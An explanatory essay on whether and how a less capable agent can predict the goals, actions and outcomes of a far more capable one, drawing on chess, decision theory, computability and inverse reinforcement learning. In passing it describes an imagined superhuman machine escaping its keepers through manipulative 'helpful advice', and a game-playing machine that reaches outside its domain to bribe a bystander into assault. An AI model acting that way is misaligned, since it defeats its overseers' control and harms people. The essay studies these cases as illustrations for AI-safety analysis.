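# Predicting the goals of agents far more capable than oneself

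## What would it take to predict the goals of a more capable agent?

The problem of predicting the goals of a far more capable agent comes up in artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers may build machines that outdo them at every intellectual task. It also comes up in the philosophy of religion, because arguments from the order of the universe to a designer depend on what a designer would be likely to make. Anybody who suspects that our world is a computer simulation has to wonder why its makers would run it. Some writers think that nobody can know anything about such goals, while others make quite specific predictions, but the two camps are often talking about predicting different things.

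An early statement of the pessimistic view appears in a rejection letter to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that surgery and a computer link raise to human intelligence. Vinge then tried a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor, John W. Campbell, rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The short-story writer Ted Chiang quotes the note in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*. Vinge could write about the chimpanzee because he and his readers knew human intelligence from their own experience, but nobody has that experience of a higher level of intelligence.

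Vinge came to think that the difficulty extended well beyond fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds greater than ours, and that writers who tried to extrapolate honestly already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Ten years later, he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in an interview that the world after that point was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

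James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), finds Campbell's verdict silly. He points out that a dog may not comprehend a human reading a book, but it surely understands a good deal about humans in its own way. The dog is a fair example, but the fiction Harris cites is weaker support, because the genius of *Flowers for Algernon* and the gene-selected winners of the film *Gattaca* only have more of the abilities readers already know. Vinge worried about a stranger kind of mind. He called a mind that only runs faster than ours "weakly superhuman", and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a single human insight.

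Yet in the same essay Vinge predicted that a superhuman machine would escape if it were locked up. He asked his readers to imagine themselves confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge could predict the escape without saying what the advice would be, but only because he assumed that the prisoner wants to get out.

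Some of the older fiction that Chiang surveys has its gap in the same place. In Edmond Hamilton's story "The Man Who Evolved" (1931) and John Taine's novel *Seeds of Life* (1951), the superhuman character dies or degenerates before he can act on his plans, but the reader does learn that he meant to conquer humankind. What the authors avoided was showing how he would do it. (A novelist can of course stipulate a goal. Someone facing a real agent has to find it out.)

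### Actions, outcomes and goals

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether he will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive. You would be just as confident if he lived across town and took a completely different route. To predict this outcome without predicting his actions, you need to believe that he wants you to make your flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get you there.

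The goal of a friend driving you to the airport is what he wants, and it can differ from the outcome. Suppose he doesn't care about your flight and is going there to meet somebody off a plane. You still arrive, and you would notice the difference only if the radio announced that his visitor's flight had been cancelled, at which point he might turn round. Or suppose he does want you to catch your flight but misremembers the way, and you both end up at an industrial estate. You can also know the actions without knowing the goal or the outcome, as when a passenger in a strange city reads the list of turns off a phone and can predict every one without knowing where they lead.

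Campbell's remark is most convincing when applied to actions. If you could predict every move a stronger chess player would make, you could play as well as that player, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to any domain too complicated for perfect play. But an observer may be less sure of a smarter agent's next action than of the eventual result, which is called Vingean uncertainty. The remark is even less convincing for goals, because a more capable mind need not have more complicated goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Anyone can understand that goal, but it is hard to find out that the AI has this goal rather than another.

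### What counts as a goal

An agent is anything that selects its actions for the outcomes they lead to. The mark of an agent is that it reaches the same outcome by varying its actions, as a driver does by taking another road when one is closed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom of the table, and asked whether gravity was therefore a genius. It isn't, because a ball that catches on a fault in the table stays there. A thermostat does pass the test, though it is a very limited agent.

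A goal is what an agent steers outcomes towards. Where exactness matters, decision theorists use a utility function, U, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent that cannot be sure what its actions will lead to ranks each action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose the fast road to the airport gives you a 90 per cent chance of catching the flight with your suitcase and a 10 per cent chance of missing it, while the slow road is certain to get you there in time for the flight but too late to check the suitcase in. Suppose also that the friend assigns a utility of 1 to your catching the flight with the suitcase and 0 to your missing it. The fast road then has an expected utility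 of 0.9, so he should take it only if he assigns less than 0.9 to your catching the flight without the suitcase. His choice of road therefore depends on how far apart he rates the outcomes as well as on their order (with suitcase, without it, no flight).

The usual justification for this framework is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes it roughly as follows: anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Aesop's fox is inefficient in this sense. He spends energy leaping for the grapes, fails, decides that they are sour, and would then refuse to pay a rabbit a small amount to fetch them, so either the leap or the refusal is wasteful.

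The theorem doesn't restrict the content of the utility function. Two equally skilled generals, for example, can fight on opposite sides. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals will therefore have trouble judging how good it is at achieving them. The same companion page illustrates this with pizza. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, so ordering a pineapple pizza would be a mistake for Alice and a success for Bob.

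An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anybody has a drive to do it, but it averts trouble that would interfere with things people do care about. An observer may therefore identify an instrumental goal correctly without knowing the final goal it serves.

Real minds may not fit this scheme well. Bostrom observes that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, lists "the messy case of human motivations" among four directions from which to test the theory built on the distinction. The scheme is therefore an idealisation, and one can use it without believing that the agent contains a written table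 of utilities.

Capability is how reliably an agent brings about outcomes that rank high by its own goals, across many situations. The idea descends from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had gone through more than 70 earlier definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

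Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments thus count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments and rejects this weighting, which rests on Occam's razor. For two closely matched agents the choice of weights could decide which one comes out ahead. It matters much less when one of them does better nearly everywhere, and that is what "far more capable" means. A more relevant difference is that Legg and Hutter's environments hand out the reward, so that the goal comes from outside the agent, whereas the goals in question here are the agent's own.

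### What the weaker side has to go on

The best-known case is the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quotes. It would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. To predict its goals, its builders could use their records of how they made it, the purpose they meant it to have, and what they see it do. But it would also be better than they are at designing machines. If it designs a successor, and the successor designs another, the builders' records describe only an ancestor of the machine whose goals people want to know.

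Arguments for a designer of the universe normally rely on the universe alone, a single product that we examine from the inside. (A designer is any agent whose choices fixed the features under discussion, whether a god, a more limited mind or the makers of a simulation.) We have no record of the design process that all sides accept, and no behaviour to observe unless we count miracles or revelation, which these arguments normally leave aside. The fine-tuning argument, for instance, starts from the claim that life is possible for only a tiny share of the values that the constants and initial conditions of physics could have had, and tries to infer a designer from that.

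The makers of a simulation would also be hard to observe, and the physics we measure might be a feature of their program rather than of the world they live in. But the simulation hypothesis already assumes that they have computers and chose to use some of their computing power on a world like ours, so if it is true, we can infer a little about their goals.

An artefact from an unknown maker, such as an alien machine on an otherwise empty planet, is much better evidence of its maker's goals than a universe is, although both are only products. Explorers can take the machine apart. If they find superconducting cables, they can guess that the maker wanted to carry electricity without loss, whatever the electricity was for. They can also compare the machine with the rocks around it, which nobody made. If they assume that the maker evolved, they can form some expectations about its motives. Bostrom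 notes that it would not be very surprising if an evolved alien cared about food, injury and its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

### Weighing hypotheses about goals

Evidence of these kinds seldom settles what an agent wants, so one has to weigh hypotheses against each other. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability one gives it before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

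P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

In words, the odds after the evidence E are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose that on a certain road, five cars are going to the city centre for every one going to the airport. The prior odds that a car is going to the airport are then 1 to 5. Half of the airport cars have a suitcase in view, but only 5 per cent of the others do. If a car passes with a suitcase in view, the likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 5 and the probability that the car is going to the airport rises from one in six to two in three.

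But the figure of one half needs a source. People drive to the airport for different reasons, and the likelihood of the evidence on "this car is going to the airport" is an average over those reasons:

P(E | H) = Σ P(g | H) × P(E | g, H)

with one term for each possible goal *g*. Say that 95 per cent of cars with somebody flying out show a suitcase, and 5 per cent of all other cars. To get one half, the watcher must suppose that half of the airport cars carry somebody who is flying out.

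If she has no idea how the airport traffic divides, she may fall back on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. She then gives a half each to flying out and not flying out. A second watcher, just as ignorant, considers three groups (people flying out, people collecting a traveller and airport workers) and gives each a third. Her likelihood is (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.35. This different division alone lowers the ratio to 7 and the probability of the airport from 67 per cent to 58 per cent, although both watchers saw the same suitcase.

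We can't count designers of universes the way we can count cars at the terminal. Some philosophers therefore conclude that the probability that a designer wants any particular thing is inscrutable, meaning there is no basis for assigning it a value.

Three questions remain for the less capable agent. Can it model the goals of a far more capable agent at all, from that agent's behaviour, its origin or the instrumental goals it probably shares with other agents? If those goals remain unknown, must the less capable agent still assign probabilities to the candidates, as the watchers on the bridge did, or may it decline? And can it compare the probabilities of the possible outcomes if a designer chose among them (the designed distribution) with their probabilities if no one did (the undesigned distribution)? The watchers had a figure for cars that were not going to the airport, but it is not obvious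 where a similar figure for undesigned universes would come from.

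## Can we predict what the agent will achieve when we cannot predict what it will do?

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its next move. According to Vinge's Principle, anyone who can foresee a stronger player's moves can play as well as that player, and none of the programmers was nearly that good. But they did know that Deep Blue would try to win and that it would succeed against nearly anybody.

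The principle is only that the weaker side cannot foresee the stronger side's moves using its own abilities in the time it has. A reader of Arbital's statement of the principle objected that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move correctly. That is true, but the game would be over long before he finished calculating the first move.

Even when we cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions, we can still make good guesses about them. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008), who plays only about two games of chess a year, describes what he could predict about Kasparov's play. Kasparov is more likely to open with his king's pawn than with his king's knight's pawn, and he won't make a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him at once. Yudkowsky is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen where it can be taken, because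 a champion might have a reason to give it up.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves. An observer who knows only the rules can give each move a probability of 5 per cent, and she will be well calibrated, meaning that Deep Blue will play about one in twenty of the moves she rates at 5 per cent. If she knows some chess, she can do better by giving moves that look sensible a higher probability than moves that look like blunders.

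Suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the observer would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. (Yudkowsky's original version randomised his own guesses about Kasparov.) The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same against either player, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. She expects to beat RandomBlue because she always plays the best move she can find, while RandomBlue plays the move she would choose in its place only as often as she thought Deep Blue would.

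The difference comes from moves that look like blunders to the observer. Suppose she gives such moves a total probability of 5 per cent at every turn. Over 40 moves, she should expect about two of them from either opponent. RandomBlue will make at least one apparent blunder in 87 per cent of its games. Most of its apparent blunders will be real, because it picks its moves at random, while most of Deep Blue's will be good moves whose point she has missed.

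This is why a surprising move is probably a strong one if Deep Blue plays it, but probably a mistake if RandomBlue does. Suppose a queen sacrifice loses the game unless it sets up a combination that the observer can't see, and she thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that such a combination exists. She thinks Deep Blue would certainly play the sacrifice if it worked, and would play it by mistake one time in a thousand if it didn't. Her probability of seeing the move is therefore about 2.1 per cent. If Deep Blue plays it, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1, and her odds that the sacrifice works rise from 1 to 49 to about 20 to 1, or 95 per cent. RandomBlue plays the move just as often, but whether or not the combination exists. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and her probability stays at 2 per cent, so she takes the queen.

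What a chess player can infer from a sacrifice by Deep Blue depends on what she already believes about how it chooses moves. Deep Blue plays a move because its search rated that move above all the others, including the ones she preferred. If she knew nothing about her opponent, she couldn't tell whether the same sacrifice was brilliant or foolish.

Strictly speaking, her beliefs don't fit together. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

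P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

The rules of chess determine who wins each complete sequence of moves. An observer who could go through every possible game would calculate Deep Blue's chance of winning by adding up the probabilities of the games it wins. She gives RandomBlue's moves the same probabilities, so she would get the same total for RandomBlue and could not expect one to win and the other to lose.

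With that much computing power she would also know which sacrifices work, so she would assign higher probabilities to good moves and RandomBlue would play well. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined Kasparov supplying the probabilities for his own moves. The commenter thought this randomised Kasparov would be a very strong player, and that if Kasparov were clever enough to solve chess, the randomised version would have solved it too.

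A real observer can't calculate the sum. She bases her opinion about the result on Deep Blue's record and on knowing that it searches for winning moves, but she can't identify those moves from this information. Vingean uncertainty is possible only because she can't work out all the consequences of what she believes.

### How sure of the result, how unsure of the moves

Chess ratings make it possible to put figures on both kinds of uncertainty. The Elo system gives every player a number based on past results, and the expected score in a game depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, which the Irish Chess Union publishes, counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player leads by D points, that player's expected score is

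E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A player rated 1500 should therefore expect about one point from a hundred games against an opponent rated 2300, perhaps from two draws. The expected score never quite reaches 1. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* points out that even a favourite with a lead of 500 or 600 points would probably give up a draw in ten or twenty games. An 800-point lead is close to the end of the scale, because the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), list 800 as the notional difference for a perfect score.

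We can arrive at the 0.99 without predicting a single move. Researchers have separately measured how well the moves themselves can be predicted. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on positions that the chess engine Stockfish 16 had evaluated, then had the networks play using their own predictions. This tests Vinge's Principle experimentally, because it turns a predictor into a player.

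Small networks picked Stockfish's best move in about 63 per cent of test positions. A network of the same size had a tournament rating of 2025, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the training data. By the Elo formula, such a network should score about 0.02 points per game against that version, so it would lose almost every game despite being able to predict roughly five in eight of its opponent's moves. If each prediction had an independent 63 per cent chance of being right, the chance of getting 40 moves right in a row would be about one in a hundred million.

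Predictors with far less training data do worse. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) reports two such predictors that found Stockfish's top move in about a third of positions. A miss doesn't always show a lack of skill, because some positions have several equally good moves, and Ruoss and colleagues broke such ties arbitrarily.

Weak players are also hard to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, a model that predicts human players' moves in fast online games from their ratings and the last few positions. It matched 57.1 per cent of their moves, more than any earlier model. This figure and the one for Stockfish come from different sets of positions, so the gap between them means little. Predicting a person's exact moves also requires predicting their mistakes, which, as Yudkowsky says, is a problem of psychology rather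 than chess.

Believing that someone is very good at chess may not change one's prediction of their next move at all. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better consists of assigning more probability to final positions that Kasparov has won.

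### What the forecast depends on

The observer must already know the goal. A Kasparov who had taken a bribe to lose would be just as skilled, and the usual forecast would be exactly wrong. (Working out an unknown goal from the moves is a different and harder problem.)

Knowing an agent's goal helps an observer predict only the features of the outcome that the goal ranks. If Kasparov is playing Black, Yudkowsky can predict that Black will win, but not where the pieces will stand at the end. Their final placement doesn't matter in chess, but an agent acting in the world may be just as indifferent to things that matter a great deal to the people around it. We can't predict what will happen to those things just from knowing that the agent will reach its goal.

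The domain must also be rich enough for one agent to outperform another. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw, so greater intelligence gives no advantage as long as players can act only within the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a tic-tac-toe machine that acts in a much larger domain than its opponent realises. It turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face.

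A task can also be so hard that superior skill makes little difference. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue this for chaotic systems, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially. They write that beyond about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate, and that no amount of intelligence would remove the uncertainty altogether. This limits what an agent can foresee more than what it can bring about. A commenter on their post replied that people cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball out of the regions where its path is most chaotic. I expect a capable agent to do the same, unless its goal requires forecasting the weather.

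The last condition is that the agent is competent in this domain and against this opposition. Deep Blue's record at chess is not evidence that it could drive a car. If the observer has good evidence of competence, she can predict the outcome without understanding the method, even when she sees it. Arbital gives the example of an engineer's sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the 11th century. He would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because he doesn't know the physics that makes it work. But if he had seen the same engineer cool ten other houses, he could predict that this one would be cool too.

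### Arguments that smarter agents are unpredictable

Some writers make the stronger claim that a smarter agent's behaviour cannot be predicted at all. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Then that person could make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

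Yampolskiy limits his version of Vinge's Principle to specific actions, which he claims nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict for a far more capable system, even if its final goals are known. He accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he says that the makers of Deep Blue could predict that it would try to win. His proof doesn't carry over to goals, because it relies on the predictor being able to match the system's performance. Someone who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play like him, but knowing that he wants to win doesn't give anyone that ability.

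Yampolskiy also quotes people who disagree with Vinge about the future as a whole. Bostrom argues that if we could work out the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, we could predict roughly what the world would come to look like, because the superintelligence would have the technology to arrange matter to suit those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule some futures out, which requires no knowledge of goals but excludes rather little. Bostrom's method would give a much more specific forecast, but it depends entirely on getting the values right.

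A different kind of argument comes from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to find a method that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such method exists. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue against the idea of a universal safety test for AI. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the reasoning in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. An AI could run an arbitrary program and start to hurt people if that program ever stopped. A test that could determine whether this AI was safe could also determine whether the program would stop, and no test can do that for every program.

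This argument concerns outcomes as well as actions, and we can extend it to goals. By Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, no method can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. If having a goal means behaving in a certain way across all inputs, no method can identify the goals of every possible program.

But engineers rarely need a method that works for every possible program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning rules out a universal test for whether a program works as a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. They still think the result puts the burden of proof on AI developers, because a highly intelligent system could probably run any program it chose. That seems right, since an ordinary computer can also run any program that fits in its memory but doesn't choose which ones to run. However, the theorem gives no reason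 to think that any particular AI is one of the undecidable cases.

A process can be unpredictable in its details and still be predictable at a larger scale. Yampolskiy cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. For some of these, there seems to be no way to find out what they will do except to run them. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the large-scale behaviour of such systems could still be predictable if one ignored the small-scale details.

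Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with what they call a paradox. Intelligence is closely tied to the ability to predict, so a system can't be that intelligent if a less intelligent one can easily predict what it will do. They develop this into an argument about deliberation, starting from the claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will come out before it has deliberated. But if there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether the system will cause harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

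The assumption about deliberation is plausible for a detailed decision, but less so for every fact about the decision. We can tell that Deep Blue's move will be legal before it starts searching, because it only considers legal moves. A safety test would need to establish a broad fact of this kind, though it may never be as easy to guarantee "harms nobody" as "is legal." The procedure might also be more complicated than the system it examines, so the system might be unable to run it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this and reply that such a procedure might itself be intelligent enough to need checking.

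The largest concession is that the argument doesn't cover forecasts that fall short of certainty, since people often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The case against those forecasts uses the good regulator theorem, which says that anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of it. But the observer of Deep Blue is only forecasting a win, not controlling anything, so a rating table is all the model she needs.

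Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that we can rely on knowledge of goals to solve the prediction problem, and this argument is stronger. If a utility function merely summarises what a system tends to do, we must predict the behaviour before we can state the function. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth and then, when somebody gives it red paint, paints the whole floor red. They grant that writing the goal in directly would solve the prediction problem, but regard doing so as a fantasy for the kind of AI that people actually build.

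So the dispute is now about the agent's goals rather than its actions. Their argument shows that nobody can simply assume they know a smarter agent's goals, but not that those goals are unknowable. Their conclusion is a little unsteady, because they decline to put a probability on a catastrophe caused by AI and then say in the next sentence that their argument makes one more likely.

### Approving a successor

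The same problem arises for an agent that wants to build a smarter agent or rewrite itself. By Vinge's Principle, it has to approve its successor's design without being able to foresee what the successor will do. Researchers call this Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the aim as trusting a future self to apply its intelligence to one's goals, without being able to predict precisely what it will do.

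One approach is to prove something general, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have proved that the action is acceptable". This covers all the successor's actions without specifying any of them. But the first agent must then trust the successor's proofs. If both use the same system of logic, the first agent must trust that whatever this system proves is true, which leads to a problem called the Löbian obstacle. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

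An agent could instead trust its successors without any such proof, but then it may never get anything done. Suppose it has to press a button, and any day will do. Today it leaves the job to tomorrow's self, trusting it to get the button pressed. Tomorrow's self reasons the same way, as does every later self, so the button is never pressed. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox.

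Research on "tiling agents", which can approve successors built on the same pattern as themselves, tries to avoid both problems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes its subject as the conditions under which an agent can reason about successors without falling into inconsistency or excessive caution. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far hold only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. An agent that delegates to its future self also starts with the goals it wants to preserve, while somebody who builds a new agent has to give it the right goals and then find out whether it has them.

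## Can its goals be read off its behaviour?

The obvious way to find out what an agent wants is to watch what it does and work backwards. In reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, engineers choose a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the other end. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it as an attempt to deduce from an agent's behaviour the utility that the agent is in effect maximising. (A reward function is roughly a utility function paid out in instalments.)

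Suppose a passenger doesn't know where her driver is going. When he leaves the ring road and takes the toll road north, she lists the places he might want to reach, works out the best route to each, and keeps the places whose best route uses the toll road.

Too many goals fit the same behaviour. A driver who takes the toll road towards the airport may be going there or to the stadium beside it. A driver who gets ten points for reaching the airport also behaves just like one who gets a single point, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which route is best. Even a driver who values every place equally might take the toll road, since no route is better for him than any other.

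The change of scale is harmless because it preserves the order of the driver's preferences. If he always takes the best route, more observation can rule out most of the other candidates. For example, if the toll road closes or he moves to another city, the best route to the airport may differ from the best route to the stadium. But no number of such tests can rule out the possibility that he values everything equally, because anything he did would then be optimal.

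To exclude him, researchers often assume that an agent usually picks better actions but sometimes slips:

P(a) ∝ e^(α × EU(a))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, and α measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. Under this model, an agent with no preferences must choose at random whatever its α. If the driver has two roads to choose from and is indifferent between them, the probability that he takes the toll road ten mornings in a row is 1 in 1,024.

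This assumption treats mistakes as random, but people's mistakes follow patterns. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A program that assumes smoking is his best choice will predict his behaviour well but be wrong about what he values.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers biases and false beliefs along with preferences. In one of their examples, a walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had simply wanted donuts, she would have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to her starting point. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café but gives far more weight to immediate pleasures, and didn't foresee that the donuts would tempt her. After three walks, two of which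 ended at the donut shop, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A program that didn't allow for this bias inferred that she preferred donuts.

In another example, the walker takes a longer route to the café. She may be avoiding the donut shop, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle bar on that route was closed. The observer has to infer her goal, her beliefs and her way of planning from the same few steps, and more than one combination fits them.

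### Planners and rewards

How bad can this get? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and turns it into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, so that

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer wants to recover the reward function R from the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume she knows π and the environment perfectly, so she can already predict every action the agent would take, and anything she still doesn't know about R isn't due to a lack of data.

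They then prove that for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives will always do. Behaviour by itself therefore excludes no goal whatsoever. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood of the behaviour given a goal is an average over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

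and it has no value until somebody supplies the prior P(p).

Suppose Deep Blue gives up its queen. Each row below shows a planner and a reward that together produce this sacrifice, where R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Planner | Reward | Why it gives up the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the move with the highest expected reward | R, so winning is good | The sacrifice scores best |
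| Picks the move with the lowest expected reward | −R, so losing is good | The sacrifice scores worst |
| Plays Deep Blue's move whatever the reward | Anything, including 0 for every result | The move is on its list |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for playing Deep Blue's move, 0 for any other | It gets a point for this move |

An ordinary traitor is easier to catch. Suppose the observer keeps her earlier figures for the queen sacrifice but allows a 1 per cent chance that the player is just as strong and wants to lose. Because there are many ways to lose, suppose also that such a player would choose the sacrifice 10 per cent of the time if it failed and never if it worked. Seeing the move raises her probability that the player wants to lose from 1 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and she now thinks it 91 per cent likely that the sacrifice works, rather than 95 per cent. If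 she had started with even odds on whether the player wanted to win or lose, the same move would have left her 82 per cent sure that it wanted to lose, and only 17 per cent sure that the sacrifice worked.

The next few moves would settle that question, since a strong player who wants to lose wouldn't deliver checkmate. But they wouldn't help distinguish the rows of the table, because a player that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose gives every move the same probability as a good player who wants to win. The likelihood ratio between these two players is therefore 1 for the sacrifice and for every later move, in this game and all others.

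The choice between the four rows matters even though they agree about everything the agent will ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a machine that watches people in order to help them. Such a machine needs to know R, because if it settles on −R it will work hard for the opposite of what people want. Hedging doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from earlier work which shows that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half the worst possible shortfall. The choice also matters to anyone facing an agent that may improve. If somebody repaired the planner in the second row so that it picked good moves for its goal, the agent would start losing games on purpose.

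### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor fails to identify an agent's goals from its behaviour. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes them both. The razor does work for most problems where many explanations fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists pick a simple one.

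Feeding the reward to the planner gives the policy for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. This step takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines of code can also turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward that gives points for each observed action. These contrived pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Anyone who has the true pair can also make its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both parts.

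For people, the true pair is probably much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects different choices. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner would have to include that difference and thousands like it, while the planner that ignores its reward only has to include the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, and they support it partly by pointing out that people have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality.

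The conjecture is less persuasive for Deep Blue, whose real description (search for moves that win) is presumably about as short as any account of its play. Simplicity then doesn't count against that description, but it doesn't single it out either, because a program that looks for the lowest score is just as short as one that looks for the highest.

One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is one character long and the program for every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, a term that nobody has managed to define. They also try measures that penalise slow programs as well as long ones, and get the same result. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the contrived pairs above,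 but they expect that other contrived pairs would meet the requirement.

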